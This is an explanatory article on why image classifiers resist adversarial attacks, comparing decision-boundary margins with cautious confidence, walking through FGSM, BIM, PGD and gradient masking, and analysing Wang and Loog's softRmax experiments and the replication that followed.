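# Larger margins or cautious confidence: experiments that identify why a classifier resists attack

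## What do margin and confidence mean, and how can each make a classifier look robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can often change the label these networks return by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as a picture that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. An attack is a procedure that searches for such pictures.

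Researchers usually test whether a classifier resists attacks by attacking it and counting how many pictures it still labels correctly. The count can be high because only a large change to a picture would flip its label, which protects the classifier against every attacker limited to smaller changes. It can also be high because small changes that would flip the label exist but the attack misses them. This can happen when the attack chooses its changes using the probabilities that the classifier attaches to its labels, and those probabilities are misleading. The classifier is then protected only against attackers who rely on them.

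### Distance to the boundary

A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surface where regions with different labels meet is the decision boundary. The input-space margin of a correctly classified picture is the length of the smallest change that flips its label. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write it for a picture x with correct label y as

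d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖, over all changes δ for which the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y.

The length ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm. Work on images often uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. A classifier with large margins in one norm can have small margins in another.

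Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack of that size. Against a perfect attack, it would equal the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and whose margin exceeds ε. Robust accuracy at every budget would then depend only on the margins, not on the probabilities.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give two standard definitions of robustness, the worst-case loss within a perturbation budget and the average smallest distance to an adversarial example. They point out that both are usually intractable to compute exactly. Testers therefore run an imperfect attack, and the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the worst-case value that a better attack could lower.

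### Scores, probabilities and temperature

Inside the network, each label i gets a raw score called a logit, z_i, and the label with the largest logit wins. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the most probable label, here 0.67. The logit margin is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, which is 1 here if the label with logit 2 is correct.

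The logit margin is positive when the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary. Wang and Loog (2022) call it the prediction margin in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* and warn against reading its size as a distance. Different networks map pictures to scores differently, so a larger prediction margin does not imply a larger margin in the input space.

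Temperature can change a classifier's scores without changing any input's distance to the decision boundary. It is a positive number T that divides all the logits before softmax is applied. Engineers use it mainly for calibration, which means bringing a classifier's stated probabilities closer to how often it is right. At T = 10, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the probabilities flatten to about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The predicted label stays the same because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Since this is true for every input, the boundary does not move and no input-space margin changes. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction, even among rescalings that mix the scores of different labels or add constants.

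A one-dimensional example shows the effect. The input is a single number x, the correct label is "positive", and the classifier gives that label the probability σ(kx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This is softmax with the two logits kx and 0. Raising k from 1 to 20 is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/20. For every positive k, the boundary is at x = 0, so the input x = 1 has a margin of 1. The loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on this input, is −log σ(kx), and its gradient with respect to x is −k(1 − σ(kx)). The table also includes a third classifier, whose boundary is at x = 0.9.

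| Probability of the correct label | Its value at x = 1 | Logit margin | Loss gradient | Input-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 0.731 | 1 | −0.269 | 1 |
| σ(20x) | 0.999999998 | 20 | −0.00000004 | 1 |
| σ(20(x − 0.9)) | 0.881 | 2 | −2.38 | 0.1 |

Going from σ(x) to σ(20x) shrinks the gradient by a factor of more than six million but leaves the margin unchanged. The classifier with its boundary at 0.9 is more confident than σ(x) and has twice its logit margin, yet a change one tenth as large is enough to flip its prediction. Ranking these three classifiers by confidence or by logit margin therefore doesn't rank them by distance to the boundary.

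The argument about order applies to each input separately, so it still holds when the temperature varies between inputs. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), for example, fits the temperature to the individual input. With two labels, a designer could in principle give every input off the boundary any confidence between one half and 1 without changing any margins.

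### How attackers use the loss

A classifier's confidence affects the usual attacks because they work by increasing the loss. For a softmax classifier, the standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the picture shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

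x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, this would be the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ limit. Small changes add up across pixels, so when n pixels have weights of average size m, the score can shift by εmn. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 79.3%.

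A neural network's loss is curved, so one long step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, BIM, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from its starting value. Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same procedure. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it starts from a random point within the budget, and after every step it projects the picture back into the permitted set:

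x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇loss)),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. FGSM, BIM and PGD are all loss-following attacks.

By the chain rule, the gradient that these attacks follow is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The weight on logit z_i is the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z_i, which is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of label i and y_i is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels and the same temperature for every input, changing the temperature changes only the gradient's length. With more labels, it can also change the direction, because the weights on the wrong labels shift relative to one another. If the temperature varies from input to input, the gradient can point away from the boundary.

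Not every attacker has access to gradients. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole network, weights included, and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, and has several ways round the lack:

- A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. It works because different networks often make the same mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers started from 150 digits, asked a commercial classifier for labels and nothing else, and trained a substitute on the answers. At ε = 0.3 the commercial classifier got 84.24% of the resulting pictures wrong, although the substitute itself reached an accuracy of only 81.20% on ordinary digits.
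- A score-based attack queries the target for its probabilities or logits and estimates the gradient from them numerically.
- A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a picture that the target already gets wrong and walks along the decision boundary towards the original.

Dividing the logits by a temperature can disrupt an attack that uses gradients or probabilities, but it has no effect on a decision-based attack, because every query returns the same label as before.

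### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack with budget ε can fail on a picture because the margin exceeds ε, so no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists and the attack missed it. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

In the special case of logistic regression, a failed FGSM attack proves (in exact arithmetic) that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for this classifier, which has two labels and a linear score w·x + b. An ℓ∞ budget ε can shift that score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM achieves this shift. The margin is therefore |w·x + b| divided by that sum. Multiplying w and b by 20 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the margin stays the same, as it does when the temperature changes.

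Deep networks offer no such guarantee. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD seldom falls far short of the highest loss on networks like theirs. They grant that isolated points with far higher loss could still exist, and the result is only weak evidence about networks whose loss has a quite different shape. Brendel and colleagues observe that simple defences can stop many attacks, which makes it very hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

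Both explanations can also be true of the same classifier. Wang and Loog credit the robustness of softRmax, their replacement for softmax, partly to larger margins and partly to cautious confidence far from the training data. Testing such a claim requires an experiment that separates the two contributions, because a single robust accuracy figure doesn't show how much each one adds.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

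Gradient masking occurs when some property of a classifier makes its gradients a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it. A step that has no derivative, or that suffers from numerical error, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the defence makes any single gradient unreliable. Very deep chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode. They add that a defence built entirely from differentiable operations can also mask gradients, if following those gradients does not lead to the highest loss. Wang and Loog use the related term "gradient obfuscation" more narrowly, for an unnecessarily rough loss surface that traps an attack in local optima. Their term does not cover a perfectly smooth loss, which can still lead an attacker the wrong way.

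Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masking. Attacks designed around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Masking still occurs, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a synthesis of work on robustness testing, describes two cases from 2025. One is TRADES, an established robust training method that masks gradients under certain settings. The other is a family of defences that use a diffusion model to clean each picture before classifying it; their robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

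The most telling sign that a test has overestimated robustness is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack, so the best white-box attack can never do worse. If the testers' white-box attack did worse, it missed some adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy they measured with it is too high. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since an average can hide individual cases where only the black-box attack succeeds.

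Athalye and colleagues list four further signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one, which suggests that the iterated attack is stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. With unlimited change an attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else, so success ought to reach 100%.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
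- A larger budget brings no more successes.

Carlini and colleagues add to these a convergence test, in which doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. They also note that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

The classifier σ(20x) shows several of these signs once a computer rounds its numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes the gradient as −k(1 − p) gets zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns x = 1 unchanged at any budget. A tester would record perfect robustness at ε = 1.2, although the boundary is only 1 away. Random sampling within that budget lands on the wrong side about one time in twelve, and a transfer attack that uses σ(x) as its substitute succeeds by moving the input to −0.2.

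That case is easy because the black-box attacks happen to be strong. When a black-box attack does worse than a white-box attack, the gradients may be sound, or the black-box attack may be weak. Score-based attacks can fail for the same reason as gradient attacks, since they estimate gradients from the same probabilities. Carlini and colleagues say the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of them.

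## How can cautious confidence defeat an attack without moving the decision boundary?

A loss-following attack succeeds only if the changes that raise the loss also carry the input across the decision boundary. With softmax and two labels, any change that raises the loss of a correctly classified input shrinks its logit margin, which is zero on the boundary. SoftRmax, Wang and Loog's replacement for softmax, gives each label full probability at a single point and less everywhere else, so moving away from that point raises the loss even when the move leads away from the boundary.

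### From softmax to softRmax

The derivation starts from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. The method gives a new point a probability for each class in proportion to the density of that class's cloud there. Wang and Loog show that softmax does the same with a network's logits. Write the k logits as a vector z, and let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so that with three labels e_1 = (1, 0, 0). Place a Gaussian of unit variance at each e_i. Since ‖z − e_i‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z_i + 1, its density at z is proportional to

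exp(−½‖z − e_i‖²) = exp(−½‖z‖² − ½) · exp(z_i).

The first factor on the right is the same for every label, so it cancels when we divide each density by the sum of all the densities. This leaves the softmax, exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A Gaussian's density falls so steeply that, far from all the centres, the nearest one usually outweighs the rest by an enormous factor. Wang and Loog wanted a slower decline and took the Cauchy distribution, 1/(π(1 + x²)), as their model. They kept its inverse-square tail and dropped the 1 from the denominator:

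p_i = (1/‖z − e_i‖²) / Σ_j (1/‖z − e_j‖²).

Without the 1, p_i rises to 1 as z approaches e_i, whereas including it would give a ten-label classifier a confidence of only 0.25 at e_i.

The softRmax probabilities become nearly equal far from the centres. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a point 1,000 units from one centre is between 998.5 and 1,001.5 units from every other. The inverse squares of these k distances are therefore almost equal, and each p_i is close to 1/k. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, softRmax gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, while softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits grow tenfold, softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.99995, while softRmax gives the three labels 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

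Softmax and softRmax pick the same label, because the centre nearest to z is always the one with the largest logit. Swapping softRmax for softmax on a finished network would therefore change its confidence without moving its decision boundary. Wang and Loog instead trained new networks with softRmax from the start, so the boundaries could differ as well.

### Confidence far from the data

Many image classifiers apply softmax to the output of a ReLU network, which alternates linear layers with the function max(0, t). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a classifier approaches 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

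Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is a linear function plus a constant inside each. As an input x is scaled up through 2x, 3x and so on, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits at αx are αVx + a, with V and a fixed. The gaps between the logits grow linearly with α, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1. The proof needs only that no two labels have identical rows in V. Dividing the logits by a temperature T does not prevent this, since αVx/T still grows without limit.

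The same growth has the opposite effect on softRmax, because as α rises, z moves further from all the centres and the probabilities tend to 1/k. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps around the training points. Far from those points every bump fades to zero, so the logits and the probabilities become equal. They called a comparable result for neural networks a very important open problem. The probabilities of a ReLU network with softRmax also become equal in the limit, but without the explicit bound they gave on how far is far enough.

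Real pictures never get that far out, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to real pictures. There is also evidence that softmax networks often become less confident on unusual pictures. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. The likely cause is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. However, Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial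 inputs.

An attack with a small budget may never come near the region where softRmax is close to 1/k. Cautious confidence can still affect the attack, because the probability of the correct label starts to fall right next to that label's centre.

### An attack that moves the wrong way

Take two labels and restrict the logits to the line z = (1 − u, u), which passes through e_1 at u = 0 and e_2 at u = 1. Let u be the input that the attacker can change. The squared distances to the two centres are 2u² and 2(1 − u)², so softRmax gives

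p_1 = (1 − u)² / ((1 − u)² + u²).

The boundary is at u = 0.5, where the distances are equal. Softmax on the same line gives p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(2u − 1)) and has the same boundary.

| u | p_1 with softRmax | p_1 with softmax | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | boundary |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 2 |

Suppose the correct label is 1, the input is at u = −0.2 and the budget is 0.8. The margin is 0.7, so adversarial examples exist within the budget. Under softmax, the loss increases with u, so FGSM moves the input to 0.6 and the predicted label changes.

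Under softRmax, p_1 peaks at u = 0, and that peak lies between the input and the boundary. The gradient of the loss at the input is about −0.23, so FGSM moves the input left, to u = −1. This raises the loss, because p_1 falls from 0.97 to 0.80, but it also increases the distance to the boundary from 0.7 to 1.5. BIM ends at the same place however many steps it takes, because the gradient is negative everywhere to the left of zero. A tester would record softRmax as robust on this input and softmax as not robust, although the margin is the same under both.

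With more labels, the gradient of the softRmax loss with respect to z, for correct label y, is

2(1 − p_y)(z − e_y)/‖z − e_y‖² − 2 Σ_{j≠y} p_j (z − e_j)/‖z − e_j‖².

The term with e_y pushes z further from the correct centre, in the direction it already lies, while the sum pulls z towards the wrong centres. Close to the correct centre the push is stronger, so the direction of the attack depends largely on which side of that centre the input lies. Under softmax, the gradient with respect to z always lowers the correct logit and raises all the others.

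The protection is therefore partial. An input at u = 0.1 is on the side of the peak nearer the boundary, so the same attack moves it rightward to 0.9 and flips its label. If training left half of a label's inputs on each side of u = 0, FGSM would misdirect half of them.

Random starts weaken the protection further. PGD with the same budget starts at a random point between −1 and 0.6. It starts to the right of the peak with probability 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, and then climbs to 0.6. Ten restarts would find the adversarial example about 99% of the time. The attacker's odds could be far worse in a picture with thousands of pixel values. BIM, which Wang and Loog used, always starts from the original picture.

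With more than two labels, even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a misclassified input within the budget. With ten labels, for example, the loss in the tail approaches log 10, about 2.30, even where the classifier is still correct. An input just across the boundary, with probabilities close to one half for two of the labels, has a loss of only about 0.69. The point of highest loss within the budget can therefore be one that the classifier still gets right. This can't happen with two labels, because the loss of a correctly classified input never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, and every misclassified input has a higher loss than that.

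Wang and Loog deny that this is gradient obfuscation. They are right under their narrow definition, because the loss surface is smooth and the attack does find a higher loss. It is still gradient masking, because at u = −0.2 an adversarial example exists and the gradient points away from it. As a check, they ran BIM on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with increasing numbers of steps, and SoftRmax's accuracy levelled off well above softmax's. This is good evidence that BIM had enough steps, but it can't rule out the failure at u = −0.2, where extra steps lead to the same wrong place.

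### The argument for a larger margin

Wang and Loog also expect training with softRmax to move the boundary itself. If some training inputs lie close to the boundary, training can lower their loss by moving the boundary away from them. It can also make the probability change more steeply across the boundary, so that even nearby inputs get a probability close to 1.

Softmax training can steepen a classifier's probabilities without limit. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that once a linear softmax layer classifies all its training data correctly, multiplying its weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. This scaling has the same effect as lowering the temperature and doesn't move the boundary. Once the probabilities of the correct classes are close to 1, the training gradients are close to zero. Wang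 and Loog argue that a badly placed boundary then hardly moves in later rounds of training.

With softRmax, the loss is lowest when z is at the correct centre, which has length 1. Larger weights would move z past this centre, so training keeps ‖z‖ near 1, which limits the weights. The remaining way to lower the loss is to move the boundary.

Suppose, for example, that the only training inputs are x = −1 with label 1 and x = 1 with label 2. If a softmax classifier gives label 2 the probability σ(k(x − 0.9)), its loss approaches zero as k grows, even though its boundary is only 0.1 from one of the inputs. For softRmax on the line above, with u = wx + c, zero loss requires u = 0 at x = −1 and u = 1 at x = 1. The only solution is u = (x + 1)/2, which puts the boundary at x = 0, midway between the inputs.

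Wang and Loog's plots of two 2D toy datasets show the same tendency. As training goes on, softmax sharpens the transition between the classes, while softRmax keeps it gradual and ends up with a boundary further from the points.

The argument is weaker for deep networks. Wang and Loog extend it by replacing the weights with the gradient of z with respect to the input. But keeping ‖z‖ near 1 limits only the size of a network's outputs, not how fast they change with the input. For example, a nonlinear network could compute u = σ(100(x − 0.9)), which places both training inputs almost exactly on their centres but has its boundary only 0.1 from x = 1. The softRmax loss is then practically zero even though the margin is small. Nothing in the formula prevents this, so finding out whether trained networks avoid it requires measurement.

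Baek and colleagues' harmonic loss is closely related to softRmax. Its probabilities are proportional to 1/d_i^n, where d_i is the distance to a centre that the network learns and n is adjustable. With n = 2 and the centres fixed at the e_i, the formula is softRmax. Their experiments measure interpretability, accuracy and the amount of training data needed, but include no adversarial attacks, so they add no evidence on robustness.

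### Results under FGSM and BIM

Wang and Loog trained pairs of networks that differed only in the final function. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, the larger VGG16 for CIFAR-10, and a pretrained ResNet50 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They did not use adversarial training. The BIM attack took ten steps of size ε/10. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

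| Dataset | Final function | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | BIM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax | 96.8 | 48.3 | 0.41 | 53.49 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | softRmax | 97.78 | 75.55 | 49.30 | 69.73 | 33.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 80.31 | 17.62 | 13.95 | 10.39 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | softRmax | 80.28 | 49.93 | 41.03 | 44.25 | 18.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 61.43 | 11.23 | 6.78 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
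| CIFAR-100 | softRmax | 61.04 | 19.31 | 11.04 | 9.06 | 2.16 |

SoftRmax is more accurate than softmax in every attacked column, and at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate without an attack. Its lead was largest on a simpler task, telling the digits 3 and 7 apart, where FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced softmax to 18.69% and softRmax to 88.71%. The lead was smallest on CIFAR-100, where BIM at ε = 0.3 reduced softRmax to 2.16%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

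One of the softmax figures is certainly too high. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, BIM left 53.49% of the pictures correctly classified, while the one-step FGSM left only 48.3%. A likely reason is that BIM took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. The baseline's measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, as softRmax's is, and softRmax's true lead could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

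On CIFAR-10, softRmax was 34 points more accurate than softmax under BIM at ε = 0.1. Either larger margins or misdirected attacks could explain the whole gap, because an image that survives the attack counts as correct in both cases. Wang and Loog acknowledge that existing gradient attacks test a model only as a whole, and they designed the average-sample attack, which does not use the loss, to separate the two causes.

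A later replication suggests that misdirection matters a good deal. Ingendaa (2024) repeated the experiments in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised. Ingendaa also added the Boundary Attack and DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. SoftRmax improved robustness under white-box attacks but not under black-box ones. Larger margins ought to help against both, whereas a misleading loss does not directly protect against an attacker who never uses it. The black-box result conflicts with Wang and Loog's own black-box test, in which softRmax did better than softmax, and Ingendaa calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions.

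## How does the average-sample attack try to separate the two causes, and what did it find?

Wang and Loog devised the average-sample attack to test softRmax. It moves a picture towards the average picture of another label regardless of the classifier's loss, so a misleading loss cannot misdirect it. A network that resists gradient attacks only because of its cautious confidence should therefore lose that protection, while a network with a more distant boundary should keep its advantage.

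The attacker first averages the training pictures of each label, pixel by pixel. If Avg_y is the average for label y, a picture x with correct label y and target label t becomes

x′ = x + ε · sign(Avg_t − Avg_y).

Suppose ink has the value 1 and a pixel averages 0.2 across the 3s in MNIST and 0.6 across the 7s. To turn a 3 into a 7, the attack adds ε to this pixel. It would add the same ε if the averages were 0.20 and 0.21, because the sign function discards the size of the difference. If the averages are equal, the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. The attack adds the same pattern to every 3 when the target is 7. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs of correct and target label, so the attack on MNIST consists of 90 fixed patterns.

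The attacker can compute these patterns without any knowledge of the network, which is why Ingendaa questions the "semi" in "semi-black-box", Wang and Loog's name for the attack. For a given ε, softmax and softRmax networks are therefore tested on the same altered pictures. Any difference in their accuracy comes from where their boundaries lie, not from how useful their gradients are to an attacker.

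### Why the attack should avoid the tail

Wang and Loog compare the average-sample attack with a targeted gradient attack, which lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss_t), where loss_t = −log p_t.

With two labels these aims are the same, because raising one label's probability lowers the other's. In the earlier example of a line with centres at u = 0 and u = 1, an input of label 1 starts at u = −0.2 and the attack has a budget of 0.8. Under softRmax, the targeted gradient attack moves the input left to u = −1, just as FGSM does, and so it fails.

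Suppose the average input of each label lies at that label's centre. The difference between the averages is 1 − 0, which is positive, so the average-sample attack adds 0.8. This moves the input to u = 0.6 and flips the label. The label also flips under softmax, which has the same boundary.

Both attacks flip the label of an input at u = 0.1, on the other side of the centre. If half the test inputs were at −0.2 and half at 0.1, softRmax's accuracy would be 50% under the gradient attack and zero under the average-sample attack. Softmax's accuracy would be zero under both.

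With more labels, the targeted gradient attack, like FGSM, also pushes the logits away from the correct centre. For ten labels and logits at a distance of 0.1 from that centre, this push is roughly 14 times as strong as the pull towards the target's centre. The average-sample attack has no such push. Wang and Loog say it is guaranteed not to move a picture towards the tail. On the line, this is true as long as ε is small enough that the input doesn't overshoot the target.

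### Reasoning from a crude attack

The argument depends on the average-sample attack being crude. If a score is linear in the pixels, changing a pixel by ε shifts the score by ε times that pixel's weight. For weights of 3, −2 and 1, a gradient attack adds ε to the first and third pixels and subtracts ε from the second, which raises the score by 6ε. Adding ε to all three pixels raises it by only 2ε.

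The average-sample pattern is the difference between two average pictures, so it marks where one digit tends to have more ink than the other. The most damaging pattern can look nothing like it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They remark that a person could not readily see how the pattern related to 3s and 7s.

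Wang and Loog therefore expect the gradient attack to do more damage wherever the gradient gives it a good direction to follow. If the average-sample attack does more damage to softRmax than the gradient attack does, the gradient attack must have missed adversarial examples, and they attribute this to softRmax's conservativeness. Softmax is the control, since the gradient attack should do more damage to it.

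They also compare the two networks under the average-sample attack itself. If softRmax is still more accurate than softmax, they attribute the remaining advantage to a larger margin. On the line, for example, the step to u = 0.6 would change the prediction of a network with its boundary at 0.5, but not of one with its boundary at 0.7.

The third attack, a targeted transfer from a substitute network, tests for gradient obfuscation in Wang and Loog's narrow sense. If a rough loss surface were trapping the white-box attack, the substitute's examples should fool the classifier more often than the white-box attack does.

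### Results on MNIST

Wang and Loog ran these three attacks on MNIST only. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The averages in the last row are Ingendaa's.

| Digit | White-box: softmax | White-box: softRmax | Substitute: softmax | Substitute: softRmax | Average-sample: softmax | Average-sample: softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.14 | 53.20 | 33.55 | 74.30 | 30.69 | 58.13 |
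| 1 | 15.05 | 46.73 | 53.41 | 60.73 | 48.77 | 63.44 |
| 2 | 10.50 | 54.00 | 25.93 | 50.42 | 16.53 | 42.26 |
| 3 | 10.31 | 51.73 | 27.16 | 58.99 | 15.54 | 37.77 |
| 4 | 13.28 | 51.84 | 37.21 | 63.03 | 26.97 | 47.94 |
| 5 | 9.33 | 52.24 | 32.84 | 64.52 | 16.68 | 46.76 |
| 6 | 12.00 | 51.52 | 35.46 | 52.14 | 24.43 | 44.56 |
| 7 | 12.11 | 52.88 | 32.46 | 60.10 | 22.03 | 45.50 |
| 8 | 9.36 | 54.38 | 24.96 | 73.04 | 18.90 | 41.93 |
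| 9 | 6.33 | 51.72 | 30.65 | 68.58 | 29.31 | 49.67 |
| Average | 10.94 | 52.02 | 33.36 | 62.59 | 24.99 | 47.80 |

The white-box attack did the most damage to softmax in all ten rows. Against softRmax, the average-sample attack did the most damage in every row except those for 0 and 1, where the white-box attack did more. The reversal is largest in the row for 3, where softRmax kept 51.73% accuracy under the white-box attack and 37.77% under the average-sample attack. In the same row, the white-box attack reduced softmax to 10.31%.

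This is good evidence that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples on softRmax, since an attack using only average pictures found some of them. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is also the standard warning sign of gradient masking.

SoftRmax leads softmax by an average of 41 points under the white-box attack and 23 points under the average-sample attack. Under the average-sample attack, the lead ranges from 15 points for the digit 1 to 30 points for the digit 5. Wang and Loog credit this remaining lead to larger margins, but they don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

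Wang and Loog write that the substitute-network attack is weaker than the white-box attack, which they take to rule out obfuscation. For softRmax that is true in nine of the ten rows, but in the row for 2 the substitute attack was stronger, leaving 50.42% correct compared with 54.00% for the white-box attack. The substitute attack was also weaker than the average-sample attack in all ten rows for softmax and in nine of the ten for softRmax, so it was not a very demanding check.

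The meaning of the table's rows is not entirely clear. The caption describes the figures without an attack as per-class accuracy and the rest as "the accuracy of all the 10 classes under adversarial attacks". The most natural reading is that each row stands for one target digit, and the attack pushes pictures of all ten digits towards it. Ingendaa instead treats each row as one correct digit, with the results averaged over its nine possible targets.

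The white-box figures for softmax fit the target reading better. An attack that made the classifier label every picture as the target digit would still leave the target's own pictures correctly classified. These make up about 10% of the test set, and the softmax figures average 10.94%. The choice of reading hardly affects the averages in the last row, because both readings cover nearly the same combinations of correct and target digit.

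Wang and Loog do not state ε for any of the three attacks, and Wang does not give it in *Sensitivities and where to find them* (2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment. Readers therefore can't compare these figures with the earlier FGSM and BIM results, or confirm that all three attacks used the same ε, which a fair comparison between them requires.

### A replication with different results

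Ingendaa had to choose the attack sizes, and used 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 0.3 for the two CIFAR datasets. Ingendaa also assumed that the gradient attack was a targeted version of FGSM. The figures are again percentages of images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Final function | White-box | Substitute | Average-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
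| MNIST | softmax | 58.17 | 84.05 | 92.73 |
| MNIST | softRmax | 82.52 | 85.50 | 82.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | softmax | 11.70 | 62.10 | 78.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | softRmax | 42.24 | 59.40 | 74.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 12.30 | 44.09 | 82.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | softRmax | 50.57 | 41.18 | 82.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 12.21 | 13.70 | 47.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | softRmax | 15.88 | 14.49 | 48.29 |

The average-sample attack did no more damage to softRmax than the white-box attack on any of these datasets. The two attacks did about the same damage on MNIST, and the average-sample attack was far weaker on the others. SoftRmax also lost its lead under the average-sample attack. It was about equal with softmax on the CIFAR datasets, but trailed by ten points on MNIST and nearly five on Fashion-MNIST.

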